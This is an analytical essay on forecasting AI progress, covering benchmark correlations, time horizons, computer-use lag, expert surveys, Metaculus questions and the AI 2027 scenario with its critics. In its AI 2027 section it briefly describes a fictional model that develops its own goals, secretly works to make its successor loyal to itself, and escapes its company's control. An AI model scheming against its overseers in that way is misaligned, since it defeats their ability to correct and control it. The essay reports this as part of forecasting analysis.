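Two abilities can correlate strongly without having anything to do with each other. Suppose that companies work on reasoning and goal pursuit separately and raise the average score on each by 20 points a year. Four models come out each year. Each is either five points above or five points below that year's average on each ability, in every combination:

| Year | Good at both | Good at reasoning only | Good at goal pursuit only | Good at neither |
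|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 15 | 15 and 25 | 15 and 15 |
| 2 | 45 and 45 | 45 and 35 | 35 and 45 | 35 and 35 |
| 3 | 65 and 65 | 65 and 55 | 55 and 65 | 55 and 55 |

The first number is the reasoning score and the second is the goal pursuit score. Within any one year, the correlation is zero, so knowing that a second-year model scored 45 on reasoning doesn't help predict whether it scored 35 or 45 on goal pursuit. Across all 12 models, however, the yearly averages of 20, 40 and 60 have a variance of 267 and the differences within a year add only 25, which gives a correlation of 267 / (267 + 25) = 0.91. In a principal component analysis, one component would account for 96% of the variance, but this "general ability" would mostly reflect the release date.

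Scores on different tests can correlate because they all rise as newer models are released. Comparing models released at the same time removes this effect, which Epoch AI warns is also present in its own correlations. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Comparing models released at about the same time can mislead in the opposite direction. If models from the same year are nearly equal, small measurement errors will scramble their ranking, and the correlation will be low even if a single ability underlies every score. A fair test requires models that were released at about the same time but differ widely in quality.

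In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to remove the effect of time while keeping the differences in quality between models. He fitted a straight line to scores against release dates and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The shared rise over time therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but not most of it. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

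Scores on different benchmarks were less closely correlated among newer models. On four of the benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and still found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

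A factor that remains after correcting for time may still not be a single ability. At any date, companies sell large, expensive models alongside small, cheap ones, and the expensive ones are likely to be better at most things because more work and computation went into them. Krakauer's five benchmarks also cover only knowledge, mathematics, science and short programming exercises, and none of them tests agents. His result shows that different kinds of exam share a factor, but not that the factor extends to goal pursuit.

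### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's second component is more relevant to the question. Its statistical significance was borderline, meaning it was barely larger than the components that random data would produce. It had positive weights for The Agent Company (0.42), a simulated workplace where agents do office jobs, and for OSWorld (0.35), where they operate a desktop computer. It had negative weights for questions about videos (−0.35) and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems (−0.26). A model with a high score on this component is better at agentic work, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level.

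When the author showed these weights to a colleague, the colleague said they described Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. The component may therefore reflect one company's priorities rather than a natural division between reasoning and goal pursuit. But if a company can change its models' scores on this component by choosing what to work on, the two abilities must be at least partly separable.

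Claude's relative strength in software engineering has lasted, but its relative weakness in mathematics may be fading. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering benchmarks than their general level would suggest. They did worse than that level would suggest in mathematics, but by less than one point on Epoch AI's scale for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or progress in other areas may have improved Claude's mathematics too.

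Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce its results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that developers have to work on separately, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, while early language models learned from ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

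Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But companies might buy such data even if training on it improved models at unrelated tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they haven't been trained on and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what the models were trained on.

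In the deep world, forecasters can use the trend in reasoning to estimate when AI will be good at pursuing goals, even if companies change their priorities. In the contingent world, this works only as long as companies keep paying for both. A company that stopped spending on training for agents could build an excellent reasoner that was poor at getting things done, so forecasters would learn more from tracking that spending than from another set of test results.

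### Predicting agents from short questions

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested the link more directly by predicting agents' scores from benchmarks that involve no agents. They first reduced the results of 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming to three components, which together captured about 97% of the variance. The first captured nearly 80% on its own. Similar components for models trained to follow instructions then went into this formula:

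agent score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three components. The weights β and the constant α come from fitting the formula to known results, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on two collections of agent tasks. For each collection, they fitted the formula without the top 10% of models and then predicted those models' scores. The models left out were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were accurate, although the models used for fitting had performed much worse. Scores on short programming exercises were especially important to the predictions.

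This result supported the deep reading in 2024, but it came from just two held-out models, before companies put much effort into training models to use tools. When developers all train their models in similar ways, abilities that are separate in principle will still improve together.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted 14 models' scores on four newer and harder agentic benchmarks, three of them in software engineering. It based the predictions on a small set of questions, about 100 in one version, from 19 ordinary benchmarks. To test the method, the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its score after fitting the method to the others. The average error was less than four percentage points, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.80. The method picked the better agent of any two models about 85% of the time, for less than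 1% of the cost of running the agents.

PACE saves money, but these numbers are weaker evidence for a single factor than they appear to be. The ordinary benchmarks contain almost 60,000 questions, and Song and colleagues selected those whose results best matched the agents' scores. Some of the questions cover planning, calling tools and finding faults in programs, which are parts of an agent's work. The method shows that results on selected short questions can predict agentic scores, but not that a general reasoning score can. It also has to be calibrated on models with known agentic scores, so forecasters can't rely on it to predict when a model will first show a new ability.

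General scores sometimes predict very little. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, an agentic coding test, differed by up to 30 points. This is partly because the MMLU scores were too close together to separate the models. The MMLU scores also came from before the final stages of training, and the agentic scores from after them. Developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools in those stages, which could account for most of the spread. The result fits the contingent world better, since models with similar knowledge became very different agents.

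*AgentVQA* (2026), a set of agentic tasks that involve interpreting images, had a rank correlation of 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images. Its spatial planning section had a higher correlation, 0.895, with a test in which models act in a simulated physical environment. These comparisons involve few models, and the researchers used only 150 of the GPQA questions. If the difference is real, other agentic tests are a better guide than exams for forecasting which model will be the better agent.

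### How far computer use trails

Even if reasoning and goal pursuit scores were perfectly correlated, one ability could reach human level years after the other, because the correlation only shows that models rank in the same order on both. To predict when goal pursuit will reach human level, a forecaster also needs to estimate the lag.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated such lags by applying the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics competitions and science questions, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months, which agrees with METR's own estimate that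 computer use was about two years behind.

Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months. METR based this on how far Tesla's system drove before a person took over, and noted that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

METR based this analysis on published scores and ran few tests of its own. For OSWorld it had only an overall percentage for each model, so it assumed that success fell with task length as it does in software, and warned that this could produce large errors. METR also couldn't say whether the lag came from goal pursuit or from something simpler. OSWorld's creators examined a sample of 550 failures and found that more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had written down a detailed and correct plan. This suggests that many agents knew what to do but couldn't click accurately. Poor clicking may not explain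 the similar lag on WebArena, where agents could read the text of web pages directly.

Agents have since become very good at OSWorld's original kind of task. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, the best model in the first OSWorld paper completed 12% of its 369 tasks, and people completed 72%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86% on a revised version, and the best system of any kind had reached 90%. Comparing these scores with the human score is not quite fair, because the human score is from the old version and XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, fixed more than 300 problems for the new one. But the repairs alone are unlikely to explain a jump from 12% to 86%.

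Longer tasks remain difficult. XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, and each task has many checkpoints. In early September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 first with 46.7% of the available credit, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. Yutori sells the agent that came second. The leaderboard doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

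Agents get partial credit for unfinished tasks, so GPT-5.5 can't have completed more than 46.7% of them in full. Its 50% horizon for computer use was therefore probably no more than about 1.6 hours. In software, the best models had reached at least 16 hours by April 2026, so the gap between the two areas was probably at least about tenfold. It was 40- to 100-fold in 2025, and these limits are too loose to show whether it has narrowed.

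The reasons agents fail have changed more clearly. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that agents now fail mainly because they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives during a task, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work, rather than because they can't control the screen or write code. These are failures of goal pursuit in the ordinary sense. As agents got better at clicking, their lag in computer use became a better measure of how hard it is to carry a plan through.

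### Four abilities and no natural scale

In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's general index from one ability to four. In their statistical model, each benchmark depends on the four abilities to different degrees. The test-takers include groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most: abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests.

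The results put AI models' reasoning years ahead of their goal pursuit, relative to people. In science, models released since 2023 have scored above every human group, which the researchers attribute more to broad recall than to research skill. In agentic work, the best models only reached the level of a skilled generalist in about August 2026, and they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 if the trend continued. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

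The four-ability model predicts missing scores much better than a one-ability model. This is good evidence that a single number doesn't fully describe ability, but the details of the four-ability model are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The calculation gave a stable set of abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a series is likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic work, where there are few human results.

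In the model, strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for an exam with many separate questions, but less so for a project. An agent that can't operate the payment page won't complete an order, however well it compares products. The researchers tried a version in which a task requires every relevant ability, but the calculation did not converge.

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, doubts that such numbers measure amounts of capability. In *General capability* (2026), he argues that tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Someone who gets six out of ten in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not "50% better".

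Epoch AI's index tries to get round this with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. With α set to 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. But those sizes come from the choice of the curve σ. Lewis points out that other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

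Lewis doesn't think time horizons measure capability in equal steps either, even though they have a natural unit. The 50% horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

This objection doesn't affect rank correlations, because stretching or squeezing a scale leaves the models in the same order. It can affect the share of variance that a principal component explains, and any claim that reasoning and goal pursuit are improving "at the same rate". Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Many of the new tests since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which may have tilted the general index towards what recent models do best.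 If designers now write more tests for agents, the index will follow goal pursuit more closely even if the models' abilities are no more connected than before.

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting when models will pass a specified test at a specified success rate. For example, the date when an agent first completes half of OSWorld 2.0's tasks in full doesn't depend on which scale of capability people prefer. A reasoning trend can help forecasters estimate that date if they also estimate how far performance on that kind of task lags behind reasoning. METR put this lag at about two years for computer use in 2025.

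## Why do surveys, models and scenarios give such different dates?

Published dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to well into the next century. Some of the spread comes from the wording of the questions, since small changes in a definition can shift the date by decades. The rest comes from disagreement about the facts and from differences in method, because extending a measured trend requires fewer assumptions than writing a scenario.

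### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked about human-level performance in two ways. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labour, the point at which it would be possible to build machines that "carry out the task" of every occupation to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116.

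These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one long task, and the second question itself calls it a task. Deciding what to do next at work is also a task. Once machines can do every task, no occupation should be left for people, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any paid job.

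The same gap appears in all four surveys in the series:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap | Ratio of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The last column divides the number of years from the survey to full automation by the number of years from the survey to HLMI. The gap between the two dates has narrowed since 2022, but only because both have moved closer to the present. The ratio has risen slightly.

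The 2024 figures come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the recent progress in agents. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), Portfolio's Hungarian account of the results. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

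### What could explain the gap?

The survey's later date for automating jobs should not reflect the time companies take to adopt AI, because both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues nevertheless accept the adoption explanation, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have ignored the survey's instruction, but adoption would have to be extremely slow to account for 69 years. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he thinks it as likely as not that less than ten years will pass between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

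Question framing is a better candidate for explaining the gap between the two milestones. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a certain probability, and the other half for the probability by a certain year. For HLMI, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. This difference can't explain the gap, because the researchers used both formats for both milestones, but it shows that wording can double the forecast time to a milestone.

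The survey also prepared respondents differently for the two questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably led them to give later dates. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such list, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption should make the HLMI date a little earlier, but a war or depression would have to be very likely for it to explain a gap of decades.

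Careless answers seem unlikely to explain this gap, because they should scatter in both directions and the gap has had the same sign four times. Some critics do blame the respondents, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and called the survey "full of contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that respondents gave similar answers to four differently worded questions about the risk of human extinction, which would be surprising if they were answering at random. The 1,714 people who gave dates for HLMI and the 774 who gave dates for full automation also seem to have been separate groups. If so, few individuals contradicted themselves, and the inconsistency appears only when the two groups' reasonable-sounding answers are compared.

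Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may think of "every task" as a long list of things a machine can do on request, and of "every occupation" as months of work with colleagues, interruptions and changing priorities. If so, the gap is partly an unstated forecast that goal pursuit will lag far behind capability. But jobs also bring physical work to mind more readily than tasks do, and the survey results can't separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment would give the same people both questions, leave out the list of jobs, and ask anyone whose dates differ which occupation machines could not yet do.

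AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions into a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a more faithful summary than either median, but it treats the gap between the answers as uncertainty about a single event, so it doesn't show how far apart two abilities will arrive.

### Montezuma's Revenge and a model Ferrari

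Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, avoids some of these problems by specifying tests. It has two long-running questions, one about the first "weakly general" AI and one about the first "general" AI. For each question, a single system has to pass every test. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier title of the first question, lists that question's criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market copied from the second question, reproduces the criteria for the second.

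| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
| Questions | 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns; a top-quarter score in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90% on average |
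| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems solved at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

Only the model car task requires a system to act in the physical world. Montezuma's Revenge requires goal pursuit inside a game, where rewards are far apart. A long Turing test arguably requires some too, because the machine has to pass as human for two hours. Neither question includes a project that lasts for days, so a system could count as "general" without being able to hold a job. A system that can do a job could also fail because it lacks the dexterity to build the car.

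In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027, and its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, a little over five years later. By late July 2026 the medians were August 2028 and October 2032, about four years apart. An undated copy of Metaculus's list has September 2027 and November 2030, just over three years apart. This copy probably dates from between August 2025 and late July 2026, because it has more forecasters than the 2025 pages and gives a 25% chance of weakly general AI before 23 September 2026. If so, the two dates first drew closer together, and then both moved later.

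These shifts are all small compared with the earlier one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recounts that, over about five years, the median forecast for general AI went from roughly 50 years away to roughly five.

The date for *weakly* general AI moved 16 months later during a year of rapid progress, probably because of the criteria. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, has not run since 2019, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent test. The system must also have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. Companies have little reason to organise the test or restrict the training data. The median date can therefore move later because nobody has run the tests, even if forecasters think the abilities already exist.

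The car may explain part of the gap. A separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), had a median of May 2029 in October 2025, about three years earlier than the median recorded for general AI a couple of months before. This suggests that forecasters expected conversational ability well before robotics, though only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, against 1,741 for general AI. A question with several conditions also has a later median than any of its parts, even if none of the parts is especially hard. If two unrelated tests each have a 50% chance of being passed by 2030, the chance that both will be is only 25%.

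### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a fixed group of experts and superforecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"; Jason Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050.

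This definition is stricter than some others and looser than HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that also used a threshold of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks but compared machines with the median worker. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Going by the definitions alone, the panel's AGI should come before HLMI. Yet the panel's date is eight years later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though the panel answered in the spring of 2026 and the researchers in 2024. Wording can't explain a difference in that direction, so the panel must be more sceptical or have thought harder about the question.

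The 2050 date is also conditional. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if they do. These figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the unconditional median is later. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same condition.

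Forecasts about what panellists will agree on are easy to misreport. In another LEAP question, the average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ a lot, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

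The panel at least has a definition. Lee contrasts it with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the next twelve months is "AGI 2027", and nobody can say in advance what would make that false.

### Disagreement about the same event

Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart even though they answered the same question. Ord points out that their distributions overlapped a good deal, and that Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was still 2045 when Ord wrote.

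*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue about why forecasts differ. It compares US adults with the staff of Anthropic, where the researchers carried out the study. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagreed mostly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about the effects of those abilities. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will be powerful, so the survey can't show which group is better informed.

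In LEAP's forecasts, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both groups expect AGI about 20 years later. A forecaster who thinks that reliable day-long software work is most of the way to human-level ability will give a far earlier date from the same trend.

### Trends and stories

An extrapolation combines a measured quantity with a claim that its trend will continue. METR's time horizon is the leading example for agents. Critics can dispute the measurements or argue that the trend should change, and a few more data points will often settle the disagreement.

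A scenario usually includes some extrapolation, but it also needs events that have no trend behind them. Suppose that a scenario has five steps:

1. Companies keep increasing their computing power at the current rate.
2. Agents become able to do all of an AI company's programming.
3. Agents also learn to decide which experiments are worth running.
4. Research then speeds up severalfold.
5. The company lets the agents work with little supervision.

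If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8^5, or about 33%. It may feel much more likely because each step follows naturally from the last.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario included the first group's. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it, although requiring both events made the scenario less probable.

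Multiplication can also make a scenario look less likely than it is, because a critic may estimate each step separately and forget that the steps share causes. Suppose all five steps depend on whether training on long tasks works well, which has an 80% chance. If it does, each step has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each step alone still has an 80% chance (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the chance of all five is 62%, nearly twice the 33% from multiplying five 80% chances, because success at one step is good evidence that the others will succeed too.

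The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome most readers care about, such as AI taking over AI research, and there may be others. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 55%.

A step that doesn't happen on schedule may still happen later. Suppose that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being on time and otherwise adds a year's delay. The scenario still has only a 33% chance of finishing on schedule, but it has a 74% chance of being no more than a year late and a 94% chance of being no more than two years late. So someone can consistently think that a dated scenario will probably turn out wrong and that something like it will probably happen soon afterwards.

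### What AI 2027 extrapolates and what it supposes

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of this kind. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. By early 2026 the company's agents make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace. In March the company has a superhuman coder, a system that can do all the programming in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best engineers. By September an AI researcher better than any human speeds up progress about fiftyfold. In one ending the company keeps racing and loses control of its systems, and in the other it slows down and keeps control.

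The growth in computing power is the most solid part of the forecast. The authors based it on chip production and spending, and expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about 2.25-fold a year. The projection of task length also starts from data, METR's measurements, though the authors thought the doublings would probably get faster. The early speed-up from AI-assisted coding is closer to guesswork. Companies had used coding agents for only a short time, so estimating how much research as a whole would speed up when programming got faster relied heavily on judgment.

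Other steps in the scenario aren't based on any trend. OpenBrain's agents have to choose promising research directions, learn continuously and coordinate by the thousand for months. A later model also develops its own goals and secretly tries to make its successor loyal to itself. This assumption is separate from competent goal pursuit, because agents could run the whole research programme exactly as the company wished, and the economic half of the story would still happen without the loss of control. Chinese spies also steal a model, and the two endings depend on a small committee's decision.

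Since 2025, forecasters have been able to base on observed trends some of what they previously had to assume. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from public evidence that the leading companies are close to handing over the *execution* of AI research completely. By November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures cover work that someone had already chosen, so they are weaker evidence that agents can decide what to study, especially since METR's staff found none of the AI tests that models designed for them useful.

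Forecasters disagree even more about whether automated research would cause an explosion of progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was only 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30 years. *AI 2027* goes from a superhuman coder, a lower starting point than HLMI, to superintelligence in under a year.

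A related pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That figure presumably comes from the superforecasters, since it is below the experts' initial 20%. If so, they thought this ability would more than double the chance of such an acceleration but still leave it unlikely.

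### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also builds models to support its dates. Its current model, released at the end of 2025, predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", which Lee describes as AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of its people. In outline, the model works like this:

1. It relates METR's time horizon to past growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and estimates how much more of both the next doubling will take.
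2. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need. This has to be much longer than most programming jobs, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.
3. The model projects computing power and research effort forward. As AI does more of the coding, algorithms improve faster and the next doubling comes sooner.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a range of dates.

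The second step matters a great deal, as the simplified calculation in the table shows, but there is hardly any data for it. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026, with the first doubling taking four months. It leaves out the feedback from AI-assisted research, and the thresholds are only examples.

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from four hours | Date if every doubling takes four months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
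|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.4 | early 2028 | autumn 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.0 | spring 2029 | spring 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 12.3 | spring 2030 | autumn 2028 |

Nobody knows which row is right. An automated coder might need only a month-long time horizon if people can divide its work into short projects, or a much longer one if its tasks involve large, messy codebases.

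In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was 2028, according to Jason Lee. His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, as Ord reports for Forethought. He therefore expects about two years between these milestones, while the LEAP panel expects about 20 between AI that reliably completes day-long software tasks and AGI. The two pairs of milestones aren't identical, but the main disagreement is that Kokotajlo expects automated coding to speed up everything that comes after it, and the panel evidently doesn't.

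### titotal's criticism

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in 2025 was simpler, and in June of that year the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of it. His main target was the assumption in the last column of the table. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

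The total never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* becomes. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The shape of the curve therefore ensures an early date, and the data on current abilities have little effect on it. Reaching a one-year horizon takes about 21 months from a horizon of 16 hours, and about 33 months from a horizon of one minute. A system almost a thousand times less capable by this measure would be only a year behind, compared with more than three years if the doubling time were constant.

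titotal also objected that METR's few data points were compatible with many curves, and that the authors had given too little justification for choosing this one. He found mistakes in the model as well, including an adjustment for AI-assisted research that implied implausible rates of progress in the past. He had no objection to people building rough models as an exercise. He minded that this one accompanied a gripping story and reached a large audience as though it were rigorous research.

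Replying for the team, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the team corrected parts of the model. But he defended the idea that doublings should get faster. He argued that if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon relative to theirs is infinite, and doublings that each take the same amount of time would never reach that point. He also argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. He added that the team's own forecasts relied on judgment as well as on the model.

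The argument about infinity shows that the curve must eventually steepen if AI is going to match people at tasks of every length. It doesn't show that the curve steepens now, or by the 10% at each doubling that brings the dates forward. METR's horizons did double faster after 2024, which fits Lifland's view, but part of the speedup may have come from the easy stretch of the scale that Fithian found below 30 minutes. titotal's criticism of the curve therefore still applies to any model that relies heavily on acceleration. It does less to weaken the general prediction of an automated coder within several years, because the simplified table gives dates between 2028 and 2030 even with a constant doubling time.

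### Scenarios for planning

According to Ord, *AI 2027* illustrates how things might go if they went fast. The year 2027 had been lead author Kokotajlo's median a few years earlier, but his median had moved to a later year by the time the group wrote the scenario. Many newspapers reported 2027 as a precise prediction. Ord expects people to dismiss the authors if the year passes uneventfully, since most readers take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

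Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top experts is very broad. The most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will reach this level by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast into American presidential terms and gets a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

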